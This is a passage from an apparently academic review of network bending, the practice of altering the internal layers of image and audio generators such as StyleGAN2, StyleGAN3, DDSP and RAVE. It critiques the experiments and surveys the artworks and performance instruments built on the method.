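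If each feature were described by two numbers instead of ten, three features might have the lists (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). Set to make two groups, k-means would put the first two features in one group and the third in the other. Broad and colleagues used five groups in each of layers 1 to 8, four in each of layers 9 to 12 and three in each of layers 13 to 16. This sorts the 5,056 maps into 68 groups, with about a hundred maps per group in the early layers. A user can also run the grouping on a single picture to get controls fitted to the face in it.

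Analysing the maps this way requires a separate classifier for every layer of every model, each trained for 100 passes through its data. Broad later called this the main obstacle for artists with little hardware, and pointed to work by Oldfield and colleagues, who factorise the maps instead.

Broad and colleagues chose the numbers of groups in advance, and this version of k-means starts from randomly picked features, so a second run could group the features differently. Unlike Besserve and colleagues, they did not check how stable their groups were. They also grouped features by where they are active, whereas Besserve's influence maps record where a unit changes the picture. Two features that are both active around the eyes will probably end up in the same group, even if one darkens the iris and the other adds the glint.

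### What the groups controlled

For the face model, Broad and colleagues show edits to one face whose effects go from coarse to fine in higher layers. Multiplying a group in layer 1 by −1 removed the facial features. Multiplying a group in layer 3 by 5 deformed the face. In layer 6, ablating one group removed the eyes and left skin in their place. Dilating another group in that layer by two cells enlarged the nose. A factor of 5 in layer 9 distorted textures and edges. A factor of −1 in layer 10 inverted the highlights on the skin, and a factor of 0.1 in layer 15 drained the colour and contrast from the whole picture.

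Finding an eye group without any labelled eyes is a real achievement for such a simple method. It is also useful to artists who train a generator on a private collection, since they have no segmentation model for it. But Broad and colleagues picked these examples, and they don't say how many of the 68 groups had an effect a viewer could name. They also didn't compare the groups with random sets of the same size. A random hundred of the 512 features in layer 6 would probably include some that are active around the eyes, so without that comparison we can't tell how much better than chance the eye group is. GAN Dissection reported such a control for its removal of faulty units.

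Wu and colleagues found many single features that do something meaningful, although the case for groups rests partly on the claim that such features are rare. They changed one style parameter at a time in a StyleGAN2 face model. Over 1,000 pictures, they computed which pixels would respond to a small change in each feature's parameter, and compared those pixels with the regions that a segmentation model marked as hair, mouth, ear and so on. Of 6,048 features, 1,871 acted consistently on one region, most of them in the middle layers. Each of these seemed to control a single attribute. For ears, separate features controlled whether the ear showed, its shape, and whether it had an earring.

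The two results can be reconciled. About 69 percent of the features in the face model failed Wu and colleagues' test for a local effect, and in the bedroom model only 421 passed. Someone who tries features at random, as Broad did, will usually not find a useful control, while someone who searches all of them with a segmentation model will find hundreds of fine controls. Even among the ten most localised features for each region, Wu and colleagues judged that between four and ten controlled something meaningful. Grouping features is therefore convenient for a user without labels, but not necessary.

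### The church behind the trees

Broad and colleagues base their argument about interpretability mostly on one experiment. They took an image generated by the church model in which trees partly hid the building. Ablating one group in layer 3 removed only a small piece of roof behind the trees. Multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees and exposed the church, which now had prominent gabled roofs on both the left and right sides.

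Broad and colleagues conclude that ablation alone cannot show what a feature or set of features does, because features can be redundant. Removing one set makes no difference if others can do the same work. Broad and colleagues direct this criticism at GAN Dissection and related work, which they describe as examining individual features. That description is too narrow, because GAN Dissection ablated units twenty at a time.

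They are right on the narrower point that an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that a group does nothing. But the church picture is weak evidence for redundancy, because the two settings they compared are not equally strong. Ablation takes the group from 1 times its normal value to 0, while multiplying by 5 moves it four times as far in the opposite direction. Even if the later layers responded in exact proportion, the multiplication would have four times the effect. It would be fairer to compare ablation with a factor of 2, or the factor of 5 with a factor of −3, since each pair changes the group by equal amounts in opposite directions.

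A threshold in the later layers is enough to make trees survive when a group of units is ablated but disappear when the group is amplified, even if the network has no spare copy of the group. Suppose a later unit draws trees with strength ReLU(10 − g), where g is the group's total activity, and any strength above 5 gives a full tree. Normally g is 2, so the strength is 8. Ablating the group raises the strength to 10, and the trees look the same. Multiplying the group's activity by 5 raises g to 10, which reduces the strength to 0 and removes the trees.

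Ablating the group removed a bit of roof, and multiplying its activations added a lot, so both results suggest that the group promotes roofs. The building may have replaced the trees, the reverse of GAN Dissection's experiment, where walls appeared once the tree units were off. An experimenter could have guessed the group's role by looking closely at the ablated picture, but multiplying by five makes it hard to miss.

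A more serious worry is that multiplying the activations by five may give later layers values unlike those they normally receive. If so, the gabled church could come from a pathway that is inactive when the network generates ordinary pictures, even if the church looks realistic.

StyleGAN2's generator already scales each feature's map for every picture, through the style parameters, so multiplying a map departs less from its normal operation than rotating or thresholding one. But after applying the style parameters to a layer's weights, the generator also rescales those weights to keep the spread of the layer's output steady. Suppose 100 of 512 equally weighted features have their style parameters raised fivefold. The rescaling divides everything by about 2.4, so those features end up 2.1 times as strong as before and the others fall to 0.42 times. An insert multiplies the map itself, and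 the rescaling doesn't correct for that. The 100 features reach the next layer at 5 times their strength and the others at full strength. The proportions are the same as when the style parameters are raised, but the total is 2.4 times larger, and the next layer wasn't trained on such input.

Ablating a whole group also puts the network in an unnatural state, so this objection applies to both methods, though multiplying by 5 takes it further from normal. Broad and colleagues show only one picture, one group and two settings. Two fairly easy experiments would narrow the question. The first is to raise the factor slowly from 1 and see whether the trees thin out while the values are still in the range that ordinary pictures of churches produce, or vanish suddenly near 5. The second is to check whether the group is more active in ordinary pictures of churches without trees.

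The nose example better supports their broader advice to try many transformations. Dilating the nose group made the nose bigger, so the size of the active patch on the map helps set the size of the nose in the picture. Ablating the group would have shown at most that it is needed to generate a nose.

### Texture that stayed behind

Transforming activation maps also exposed a fault in StyleGAN2 called texture sticking. When an artist animates a translation or a rotation, the large shapes move but the fine detail stays fixed to the same pixels. This also happens without an inserted transformation, when a user makes a video by moving gradually from one list of random numbers to another. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) gives the example of a beard whose texture seems stuck as the head changes position.

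Karras and colleagues demonstrated the fault by averaging many slightly different versions of one picture of an animal. Much of the fur stayed sharp in the average, whereas it would have blurred evenly if the hairs had moved with the body. They concluded that the coarse features in StyleGAN2 mostly control whether a detail appears and have little effect on exactly where it appears.

A detail can stick to a pixel only if the network can tell pixels apart. Karras and colleagues identified several sources of positional information, including the edges of the picture and the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds at each pixel. The hardest to remove is aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a grid is too coarse for the signal on it. For example, the crudest way to enlarge a map is to repeat each value, so the row 3 7 becomes 3 3 7 7. Values can now change between the second and third cells but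 never between the first and second, so later layers can distinguish odd cells from even ones. The generator doubles its resolution eight times between the 4 by 4 block and the finished picture, and the information from all the scales together is enough to reconstruct a pixel's exact position. Better enlargement filters leave fainter traces of position, but training can amplify even these.

Their solution, StyleGAN3, treats each map as samples of a smooth, continuous picture and requires every layer to be equivariant. They replaced the learned 4 by 4 block with a wave pattern that they could shift or rotate exactly, removed the noise, and extended the maps slightly beyond the edges of the picture. They also used much stricter filters. ReLU-like functions create sharp corners that a grid cannot represent, so StyleGAN3 enlarges each map before applying the function, then filters and shrinks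 it again. For rotation, they also used filters that are the same in all directions and convolutions that cover only one cell at a time. A one-cell convolution cannot subtract a cell's left-hand neighbour, so it cannot act like the edge detector above.

To measure the result, they shifted or rotated the input and compared the picture with a shifted or rotated version of the original. The scores are in decibels, and higher is better. StyleGAN2 itself has no score, because nobody can shift its learned block exactly, so the second row serves as the baseline. These figures are for faces at 256 by 256 pixels:

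| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Translation | Rotation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – |
| StyleGAN2 with the wave pattern as input | 4.79 | 16.23 | 10.81 |
| StyleGAN3, translation version | 4.62 | 63.01 | 13.12 |
| StyleGAN3, rotation version | 4.50 | 66.65 | 40.48 |

A score of 16.23 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percent of the full range of brightness, and 66.65 decibels to about 0.05 percent. For rotation, the error fell from about 29 percent to just under 1 percent. Removing the noise did not improve the translation score. The gains came with the treatment of edges and, above all, with the filters. Picture quality got worse for a while before the last changes restored it.

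Broad considers StyleGAN3 a product of network bending's influence because NVIDIA's researchers cite the network bending paper and translate and rotate internal maps in their demonstrations. They may well have taken the idea of testing a generator this way from that paper. But they use videos made without bending to introduce the problem, and their stated aim is a better generator for video and animation.

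The repair makes rotation less useful to an artist. In a fully equivariant generator, rotating all the maps of any layer only rotates the picture, which any image editor can do. Rotating the maps in StyleGAN2's early layers gave strange results because later layers did not preserve the rotation. To get something comparable from the rotation version of StyleGAN3, an artist would have to rotate only some features, or use a transformation that the design does not protect against, such as thresholding.

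### When the insert is itself trained

All ten transformations are fixed, and a person chooses which one to apply and sets its parameters. Aldegheri and colleagues instead put a small trainable network in the same place and chose only its goal, a line of text such as "Brutalist anime robot". They used a generator of butterfly pictures because they reasoned that a narrow subject would make it easy to see what the inserted network had added.

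Their insert takes all the maps of one layer and returns the same number of maps at the same size. The basic version has two convolutional layers with a non-linear function between them. Placed after the generator's sixth layer, which has 64 features, it contains about 74,000 trainable numbers. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions, turns the generated picture and the text into lists of numbers. Training adjusts the insert, but not the generator, to bring the two lists closer together. It runs for 1,000 steps of 16 pictures each and takes about three minutes on one consumer graphics card.

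An insert trained this way tends to make all the pictures alike, because one good answer to the text suits every butterfly. Aldegheri and colleagues therefore tried a second objective, which also pushes the pictures in each batch apart:

L = −log [ exp(Q·K⁺/τ) / ( exp(Q·K⁺/τ) + Σ exp(Q·K⁻/τ) ) ]

Here Q is CLIP's list for one picture, K⁺ is the list for the text, each K⁻ belongs to another picture in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the formula reacts to differences. With one other picture and τ at 0.1, L is about 5.0 if the first picture matches the text at 0.3 and the other picture at 0.8. If the match between the two pictures drops to 0.4, L falls to 1.3, although neither picture matches the text any better. In their samples, this objective gave a wider range of colours and textures.

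They also tried giving the insert each cell's position by adding its coordinates to the maps. With the prompt "French flag", this version separated areas of colour more cleanly than the basic one but still failed to produce three vertical stripes. Another version reordered the rows or columns of the maps before the convolutions. The outline of the butterfly stayed visible to some degree in all versions.

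The usual distinctions don't separate this method well from fine-tuning. As in fine-tuning, gradient descent on a goal finds the insert's numbers, and they affect every picture the model makes while the insert is in place. StyleGAN-NADA, which Broad classifies as divergent fine-tuning, also uses CLIP to steer a generator towards a text without new training pictures, although it changes the generator's own weights. Keeping the original weights frozen doesn't distinguish the method either, because LoRA does the same and counts as fine-tuning.

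Unlike fine-tuning, the insert adds a non-linear function that, like a threshold, can't in general be absorbed into the existing weights. The user can also remove it to get the original butterflies back. These are engineering differences, and as a way of making pictures, the method seems best described as fine-tuning with a removable part.

A trained insert is much less like Broad's inserts when used to learn about the generator. When someone dilates a map and the nose grows, the operation is fully known, so the result is evidence about the map. A trained insert is another neural network whose workings nobody has examined. If a robot appears in place of a butterfly, the generator's later layers may already have contained the features needed to draw it, or the insert's 74,000 numbers may have supplied most of it. The surviving outline suggests that the generator still contributes much of the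 image, but the pictures alone can't show more than that.

Aldegheri and colleagues print the first 16 pictures for each of several prompts without selecting the best, which is more than most demonstrations offer, but they took no measurements. Broad and colleagues also judged their results by eye. They write that the bent pictures lie markedly outside the training distribution, and the faces clearly support this, but they calculated no distance. They could have used the FID to rank the transformations by how far each one moves a model's output from its training photographs, although the FID would not have distinguished an inventive picture from visual static. They also left open whether the controls are predictable enough to learn and surprising enough to be worth learning. They wrote that finding out would require an interface and a study of people using it, neither of which they had.

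## Artworks made by altering image generators

Artists used network bending before it had an interface. Broad made the first pictures in hand-coded experiments in 2019, and other artists began using the published software in 2020. Broad documented several works in enough detail to trace a picture to a particular change in a particular layer, but the works by other artists are less well documented.

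### Three works made from a model of faces

*Teratome* (2020) is a series of still portraits with photographic skin and hair on impossible bodies. The name comes from teratomas, tumours that can contain hair, teeth and bone. To make the portraits, Broad set activation maps to zero or inverted them, at first across a whole layer and later in a random selection of its features. These changes had the most effect in the first few layers, which Broad calls the "higher" ones. In the artist's statement on AI Art Online, Broad attributes the portraits' realism to the later layers, which add fine detail to the distorted forms. Broad chose the most striking pictures by hand from a large batch, so they are not typical of the method's output.

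In their journal article of December 2021, Broad and colleagues list *Teratome* among works made with StyleGAN2, but in the thesis Broad traces it to experiments on the first StyleGAN. The thesis is probably right, because Broad made the images in 2019 and NVIDIA published StyleGAN2 only in December of that year.

For *Disembodied Gaze* (2020), Broad reversed the experiment that had removed the eyes from a face, and ablated everything in the layer except the eye group. The eyes stayed intact, surrounded by what Broad and colleagues describe as a field of texture resembling hair and skin. Both accounts of the artwork place the eye group in layer 5, but the captions to the picture with the eyes removed place it in layer 6. The two layers are the same size and have five groups each, so Broad ablated four of the five in either case.

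Broad also noticed a "ghostly smile" in these pictures. It could be a blurred mouth from layers 1 to 4 rather than a product of the eye features, because StyleGAN2 adds coarse colour from those layers to the picture without passing it through layer 5.

The finished piece is a 13-minute looping video in which one identity gradually changes into another. Such videos were very common between 2016 and 2020, and Broad found their constant morphing nauseating and somewhat gimmicky. The morphing no longer bothered Broad once most of each face was gone and the eyes stayed fixed. The generator makes square images, so Broad wrote an extra transformation to produce a cinematic format. It mirrors the activation maps and widens them with zeros at the sides. The join is invisible because the features near the edges were already at zero. Broad left this transformation out of the public software because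 wrong settings could crash it.

*Fragments of Self* (2021) grew out of a commission from the band 0171, who asked Broad in early 2020 for record covers based on their portraits. Broad first found the generator's closest match to each band member's photograph. Broad then tried combinations of random and layer-wide transformations in batches of 20 pictures, and made 100 or 1,000 more whenever a combination looked promising.

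The band turned down the first set because the pictures had the gothic look of a scratched black-and-white press photograph, which did not suit synth-pop. Broad then used new headshots taken in front of a colourful painting, and increased the distortion because the band didn't want distorted faces that were still recognisable. He had to adjust some settings that had worked on the first portraits but failed on the new ones. Bending is therefore harder to master than an ordinary image filter, because an artist who learns what a transformation does to one face can't be sure what it will do to the next.

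Broad then applied milder versions of the same settings to a holiday selfie. No single picture looked much like Broad, but the likeness grew much stronger when Broad scrolled through the pictures quickly. Broad posted a loop of 1,000 pictures, lasting about 40 seconds, on social media, and continued the work after the curator Luba Elliott asked for a contribution to *Reflections in the Water*, an online exhibition on the platform Feral File. Elliott's notes compared working with AI to looking into a pond. One of Broad's headshots had produced a nearly uniform off-white background, and when Broad ablated random features, the face dissolved into it like a reflection in disturbed water.

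Picking new random features for every frame made the video too chaotic to suggest water, so Broad used Perlin noise, a kind of randomness that changes gradually. Each feature in the layer has its own noise value, which varies over time, and the feature is on or off depending on which side of a threshold that value falls. For example, if features are off below 0.5, a feature whose noise is 0.42, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58 over four frames is off for two frames and then on for two. Independent random numbers might have switched it at every frame. Broad adjusted the threshold until each frame showed only a small piece of the face and the whole likeness appeared only in motion. He made the piece while recovering from long Covid, and later connected it with having felt like "a fragment of my former self".

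It is uncertain here too which layer was altered. Broad and colleagues name the second layer in the 2021 article, but Broad names layer 5 in the thesis. Both layers have 512 features, so the article's mention of 512 does not show which one was used. The choice would make a visible difference, because a cell in layer 2 covers 16 times as much of the picture as a cell in layer 5. Broad gives a fuller account in the thesis and connects layer 5 with the intended water effect, but the article appeared in the same year as the work.

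### A family archive, flowers and drums

Jen Sykes, an artist and lecturer at the University of the Arts London, trained a generator on digitised slides of her family's migration from Canada to England. For *Fields of View* (2021), she used feature groups to generate only the sky or only the mountains from those scenes. For *The Offing* (2022), she isolated groups related to sky and land and made an animated sequence of rotations. Broad, who describes both works, does not specify which layers she used. Sykes compares the process to cameraless film-making because it alters what is already in the archive without adding footage.

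Derrick Schultz's *You Are Here* (2020) uses bending as one step among several. According to Broad, Schultz trained a StyleGAN2 model on illustrations of flowers, made a video that moves between them, and used bending to rotate the imagery inside the network. Schultz then used BigBiGAN, a second image model, to produce a new version of each frame. A third model, Super SloMo, generated intermediate frames that stretched the video to 1,000 times its length. The 2021 article by Broad and colleagues describes a different sequence, with custom image-translation models in place of BigBiGAN and a final stage that increases the resolution. Schultz wanted to stand apart from other artists who were training StyleGAN on similar pictures. Because so many models were involved, it is hard to tell from the finished video how much the rotation contributed.

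Hans Brouwer tied bending to music in *Ouroboromorphism* (2020), made with a StyleGAN model trained on abstract images. Features of the sound control the list of numbers from which the generator makes each picture. Broad recounts that a kick drum also triggers a zoom inside the network, and a snare drum triggers a sideways shift. Brouwer argued that these additional movements let the video convey more musical information in the same time. Like Broad, Brouwer got a wide picture by mirroring activation maps in an early layer. Brouwer also rewrote some of the model's weights. *Towards Kinetic Manipulation of the Latent Space* (2024), a paper on controlling generators during live shows, calls Brouwer's system the most notable earlier effort and lists bending among its techniques, along with injected noise and style mixing.

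### Instruments for performers

Brouwer wrote code to connect drums to a generator, and Autolume, from the Metacreation Lab at Simon Fraser University in Canada, lets people do something similar without programming. Its first version was for VJs, who perform live video to music. It measured the music's loudness and pitch and how sharply each note began, and turned these into a path through the generator's possible inputs (Kraasch and Pasquier, 2022). Meanwhile, the performer could improvise with the knobs and sliders of a MIDI controller, the kind musicians use for synthesizers. These controls could adjust network bending, among other things.

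*Autolume 2.0*, by Sobhan, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, describes the later version of the software, which covers the whole process from preparing a small collection of pictures and training a model on it to playing the model in real time and enlarging the results. It runs on a Windows machine with a mid-range NVIDIA graphics card or on a recent Mac, according to the Metacreation Lab's *2026 Online Workshop Series*.

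Early versions of Autolume drove installations at a sound art festival in Istanbul in 2021 and at Light-Up Kelowna, in Canada, in 2022, according to the Metacreation Lab's *Autolume* page. In September 2024 the lab showed four Autolume works at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz. One of them, *Autolume Mzton*, takes its movement from a piece by the French band Robonom, and Ars Electronica likens its look to early experimental analogue cinema. Artists can also use Autolume without bending a network. For *Dreamscape*, another of the four, the artist Erica Lapadat-Janzen and the lab searched a generator's ordinary outputs by hand and selected 12 stills and 9 video loops, according to the lab's *Dreamscape* page.

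Public announcements about Autolume from 2025 and 2026 mainly concern research and teaching. *Autolume* (Sobhan, Abuzuraiq and colleagues, 2025) presented the software at the Expanded conference in Linz, where it received an honourable mention. The University of Victoria's *Training the Muse* (2026) advertised a free workshop on 28 February and 1 March, after earlier ones in Toronto, Montréal and Berlin. These announcements are good evidence that artists want to learn the software, but they give little indication of how often anyone bends a network on stage.

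Zheng's StyleGAN-Canvas, presented in 2023, uses a specially trained network to convert a webcam picture into an input for StyleGAN3, fast enough that the generated image follows what happens in front of the camera. Broad lists its controls as erosion, dilation, multiplication, shifting, rotation and scaling. Zheng also calculated feature groups for StyleGAN3 and built them into the interface. Performers need these groups for the rotation control, because rotating a whole layer in StyleGAN3's rotation version only rotates the picture.

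### Could the pictures have come from anywhere else?

Broad considered an experiment worth publishing if its pictures were too distinctive to reproduce by any other method, including the usual ways of using generative AI. Broad thought *Disembodied Gaze* would be "near impossible to make any other way". In 2021, Broad and colleagues had made the weaker claim that bending gives results unlike "anything that could be easily created using conventional media editing software".

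Mario Klingemann's *Neural Glitch* counts against the stronger claim. In 2018, a year before Broad's first experiments with bending, Klingemann produced pictures unlike the training data by randomly corrupting the weights of trained GANs. Some of these corruptions have close equivalents in bending. Deleting a feature's outgoing weights, for example, amounts to ablating it. Swapping two complete filters in a layer, along with their biases, would swap their activation maps, which an insert could also do. But none of Broad's ten transformations reproduces an exchange of weights between different layers.

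*Disembodied Gaze* could probably have been made by editing weights, with those leading out of the four unwanted groups set to zero. StyleGAN2 would then rescale the remaining weights, making the eye features stronger, so the frames would not match the originals exactly, but the pictures would probably be similar.

Bending has a clearer advantage when the change has to vary over time. Klingemann's corruption applies to every picture alike, which suits a search for one strange model. In *Fragments of Self*, the set of switched-off features changes from moment to moment, and in *Ouroboromorphism* the zoom has to coincide with the drum. Rewriting the weights for every frame could achieve the same thing, but it would be roundabout. So Broad's claim is reasonable if it means that the works would otherwise have been very laborious to make.

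It is harder to judge whether they *look* like nothing else. Broad relied on personal aesthetic judgement, which Broad acknowledges weakens the evaluation, and did not ask viewers to compare bent pictures with the best imitations made by other means. Such imitations have become easier to make since 2021, because a user can now ask a diffusion model for "a pair of eyes in a field of skin". A prompt would help less with *Fragments of Self*, where one particular person has to stay recognisable while hundreds of features switch on and off on a schedule.

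Cole and colleagues make a related claim about their bent videos, which they say feel rooted in the neural network itself and not like imitations of older analogue or digital glitches. Any bent output comes from the network, but the evidence that these videos don't look like imitations of older glitches is the makers' own impression.

### What the works owe to the training data

Broad's wish to stop imitating data began with *Blade Runner – Autoencoded* (2016), for which Broad trained a network on every frame of *Blade Runner*, just under 200,000, and had it reconstruct the film. In an interview with Verse, Broad recalls that Warner Brothers had the video removed from Vimeo, then withdrew its takedown notice after a journalist asked about it. The Whitney Museum in New York later showed the work, but Broad dreaded a legal letter before each exhibition and felt uneasy about having built a reputation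 on someone else's film. Broad's subsequent doctoral research was about using generative AI without "deriving value from someone else's work".

Network bending, which Broad presents as "data-free", still depends on the data used to train the generator. *Disembodied Gaze* and *Fragments of Self* use NVIDIA's StyleGAN2 face model, which was trained on a large collection of Flickr photographs. The eyes in *Disembodied Gaze* are convincing because the generator learned from so many photographs of eyes.

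Broad replies that "data-free" refers only to the intervention, which uses no data even though the model was trained on some. Fine-tuning a generator on new pictures makes its output more like those pictures. A rotation or an ablation contains nothing from anyone's pictures, and Broad uses it to make the output less like the pictures the model learned from. The difference matters to Broad morally, because companies profit from the collected labour of artists when their models imitate it, often without consent. It also matters aesthetically, because a culture that only reproduces what it already has does not develop. Broad therefore sees the intervention as the creative act and the trained model as its raw material.

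This answers the charge of copying well, since nobody would mistake a *Teratome* for one of the Flickr portraits, but it doesn't answer the charge of dependence well, because bending a model does nothing for the people whose photographs were used to train it. Broad partly concedes this in a footnote. To test bending on audio, Broad trained a model on a personal collection of legally bought music, and the footnote admits that this "does take away somewhat" from the data-free stance. It's hard to see why using a model that Broad trained should weaken that stance if using one that NVIDIA trained does not.

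Artists can also choose the training data. Sykes trained on her own family's slides. In promoting Autolume, the Metacreation Lab condemns the "vampirisation" of online artworks by large models and invites artists to train on works they have selected. Choosing the data deals with consent far better than bending does, provided that the artist has a right to the pictures. The software can't guarantee that, and the lab's page on *Dreamscape* allows for training on works that are the artist's own "or otherwise". The model may also have learned from pictures outside the artist's collection. Broad reports that almost all the trained StyleGAN2 models shared online started from NVIDIA's face model, so an artist who fine-tunes one of them on landscapes still begins with weights learned from strangers' faces.

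Of Broad's works, *(un)stable equilibrium* fully answers the objection, because Broad made it without training data. Broad told Verse that its two generators at first copied each other and converged on dull grey blobs. Broad then rewarded each generator for producing a wider range of colours than the other, and they produced abstract fields of colour. These images contain none of the eyes, hair and skin that make the bent portraits unsettling, because those features came from the training photographs.

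## Sound: altering neural synthesizers

Music takes time to play, so a musician can change an intervention partway through a sound and hear the difference. Its possible effects depend on how the network makes sound. Musicians and researchers have altered networks that generate spectrograms, set a synthesizer's controls, or produce the waveform directly.

### How a network makes sound

A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing loudness. A network that can generate pictures can learn to generate spectrograms, and a separate program converts them into audio. Every transformation from the StyleGAN2 experiments can still be used, although some make no musical sense. The conversion is a weak point because an ordinary spectrogram doesn't record where each wave is in its cycle, so the program has to estimate it.

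DDSP (Differentiable Digital Signal Processing), which Google's Magenta team released in early 2020, uses a network to operate a conventional synthesizer. The network receives a stream of pitch and loudness values, usually taken from a voice or an instrument, and outputs settings for a bank of 101 oscillators and a noise filter. In *Studio report*, Yee-King and McCallum (2021) sent their model 250 of these values per second. An intervention can produce settings that no real instrument's sound would require, but the synthesizer still outputs a mixture of oscillator tones and filtered noise.

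RAVE generates a waveform, the sequence of values, called samples, that drives a loudspeaker. Caillon and Esling (2021) reported in *RAVE* that it produces audio at 48,000 samples per second and, on a laptop processor, runs 20 times faster than playback. It is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses sound into short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and a decoder turns those vectors back into sound. In the original version, the encoder turns each block of 2,048 samples, about 46 milliseconds of sound, into a vector of 128 numbers, and the decoder draws on 16 successive vectors at a time (Caspe, Shier and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction*).

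A RAVE model trained on drums turns a person's humming into drum sounds that follow it. A player can also edit the latent vectors, or alter the layers of the encoder or the decoder. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), playable models of this kind train on hours of audio, while text-to-music systems need tens of thousands of hours. Musicians can therefore train one on their own recordings.

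### Removing and doubling the attack

Broad trained a variational autoencoder for spectrograms on a personal music collection. Broad and colleagues cut 3,461 tracks into short pieces, each 128 time steps long and 513 frequency bands high. Each piece lasts about three quarters of a second at the sampling rate of a CD. Four layers of the decoder can be bent. Together they have 960 features, which the feature-grouping algorithm sorted into 18 groups.

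They then passed a clip from outside the training set through the unaltered model, and again with one group changed. One group in the first layer controlled transients, the short bursts at the start of a note or drum hit. Ablating the group suppressed the transients, and multiplying it by 2 made them stronger. In the third layer, eroding a group weakened the low and middle frequencies, and dilating it strengthened them.

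The transient test is better balanced than the church experiment, because ablation and doubling are equally strong changes, and the transients responded to them in opposite directions. But Broad and colleagues tested only one clip, judged the result from its spectrogram, and again did not compare it with the effect of changing a random group.

A more exploratory recipe, applied to a drum break, eroded a random quarter of the features in layer 1, dilated a quarter in layer 2, thresholded all of layer 3 and multiplied a quarter in layer 4 by 1.5. Each run picks different features, so it gives a different version of the break that a producer could layer in a track.

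Rotation and scaling, however, did not carry over to sound in any meaningful way. Broad and colleagues don't explain why, but the axes of a spectrogram suggest reasons for both. A held note is a horizontal line and a click is a vertical one, so a quarter turn changes each into the other. Scaling changes the ratios between a note's harmonics. Suppose the first three harmonics are in bands 20, 40 and 60. Broad's transformation shrinks a map towards its centre, which is band 256 in the finished spectrogram. At half size, the harmonics land in bands 138, 148 and 158. Their frequencies are no longer in the ratio 1:2:3, so the note becomes a clang. Shrinking towards the bottom edge would put them in bands 10, 20 and 30, which is the same note an octave lower. Scaling might therefore work from that edge, though the later layers would still alter the result.

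### An oscillator inside DDSP

McCallum and Yee-King, in *Network Bending Neural Vocoders* (2020), faced a worse version of the same problem. In a DDSP model, a layer's activations form a grid with time on one axis and the layer's units on the other. The order of the units means nothing, and rotating the grid smears events across a four-second block. They kept ablation and inversion, added a shift along the row of units, and introduced a transformation made for sound, which adds a slow wave to an activation:

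h becomes h + d·sin(2πft)

Here f is the number of cycles per second, d is the depth and t is time. In the small network from the start, with x = 1, d = 0.2 and f = 5, h1 would move between 0.8 and 1.2, and the output between 4.4 and 5.6, five times a second. Electronic musicians call this a low-frequency oscillator, which on an ordinary synthesizer might open and close a filter.

Yee-King and McCallum tried it on a model trained on about 12 minutes of Whitney Houston's unaccompanied singing. When they steadily raised the speed of the wave, the sound changed with it. They could use a wave depth of 2.5 in the first fully connected layer, but in the second they used about 0.2 to keep the output from turning into noise. With other transformations, they again found that changing the first layer altered the timbre in the most interesting ways, while changing the last had cruder effects. Changing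 the recurrent layer between them, which carries information from one moment to the next, had little audible effect. Thresholding even a few units in the last layer produced heavy white noise.

Ablating units in the first layer produced a vibrato, which was faint with 65 percent of the units removed and strong with 95 percent. In the standard DDSP design, the pitch goes directly to the oscillators as well as into the network. If these models kept that design, changing the activations could not change the pitch, so the vibrato must have been a wavering of loudness or tone colour. That design would also explain why the sung pitch often stayed recognisable under heavy bending.

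Yee-King and McCallum developed the software with one composer, for a piece for singer and neural network. In the first version, the composer had to write settings in an unfamiliar text format and wait for an audio file, which was too slow for trying things out. The second version had sliders and played in real time, and a third added MIDI control. It ran without a graphics card because it extracted the pitch beforehand, which had been the slowest step. The program still chose units at random, but the composer could now vary the proportion of units during a performance, like a volume control for the effect.

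The Japanese artist and DJ Nao Tokui also plays sound models live. NeurIPS's *Emergent Rhythm* describes a set in which he manipulates several models on stage and mixes the loops they generate, and everything the audience hears comes from a network. The description doesn't specify whether he changes the models' internals or only their inputs, so the set is better evidence for networks as stage instruments than for bending. His reason for working this way would also apply to bending: "I want to be in between chaos and control," he says in *Nao Tokui in Conversation with Stephen Roddy* (2023), adding that he gets bored on stage without constant inspiration.

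### Brave, a box with knobs for a network's weights

Manz and Grierson, in *Brave* (2025), put RAVE into a stand-alone instrument. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, runs the model inside a 3D-printed case, with a fan to stop it overheating and an added board for headphone-quality sound. The case has rotary knobs and a 4.3-inch touchscreen on the outside. The software is Błażej Kotowski's modified version of a tool for running RAVE in the music program Pure Data.

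Brave's controls change the model's learned weights and biases, unlike the inserts in DDSP. The screen plots one layer's values as a curve, which the player can redraw with a finger or transform with the knobs. The last column shows each change applied to the small network's output weights. Before any change, these weights are 3 and 1, and the network's output is 5 at x = 1.

| Control | Effect on the chosen layer | In the small network |
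|---|---|---|
| Layer knob | Chooses the layer | No change |
| Scale knob | Multiplies every value | Times 2: weights 6 and 2, output 10 |
| Δy knob | Adds the same amount to every value | Minus 0.5: weights 2.5 and 0.5, output 3.5 |
| Δx knob | Slides the values along the curve | One place, wrapping round: weights 1 and 3, output 7 |

The published sounds come from a model of the darbouka, a goblet-shaped drum. Adding 0.47 to the biases of the first encoder layer shortened the ring of each hit. The web page *Brave-Samples* lists four more settings, including one that multiplies a layer's weights by −0.79.

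All five changes are in the encoder. The decoder, which makes the sound, is unchanged, so a player could in principle have produced each example by editing the latent vectors that the decoder receives. Bending the encoder is a quick way to find such vectors, but it does not extend the range of sounds the decoder can make. Changing the decoder's own layers might extend that range.

Manz and Grierson present the instrument as a remedy for sameness in AI-generated music and promise "output diversity" in the paper's subtitle, but they didn't measure diversity. Their evidence is two spectrograms, from before and after one change, plus sound files and players' remarks. They could have played one drum loop through a hundred settings and compared how much the outputs varied with how much the unaltered model's outputs vary across a hundred different loops.

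The user study had six participants, aged 24 to 36, who tried the instrument on headphones in a home studio and then answered open questions. Their comments are more informative about playing the instrument than about its range:

- One found the knobs more predictable than the touchscreen. Adding to the values of layer 17 seemed to halve the rhythm every time.
- Another found that sliding the values changed rhythm more than timbre.
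- A third enjoyed pushing the sound as far as it would go, and came across metallic, string-like noises.
- Two thought that the layers with fewer values were easier to control or gave more contained results.

Four of the six participants wanted an indication of where they were in the network, and one described feeling "lost". Four mistook the curve on the screen for a waveform or complained that it looked like one. Several wanted to save the sounds they found. Manz and Grierson made the knobs more sensitive and moved the reset function to the layer knob, but left saving and a position display for later.

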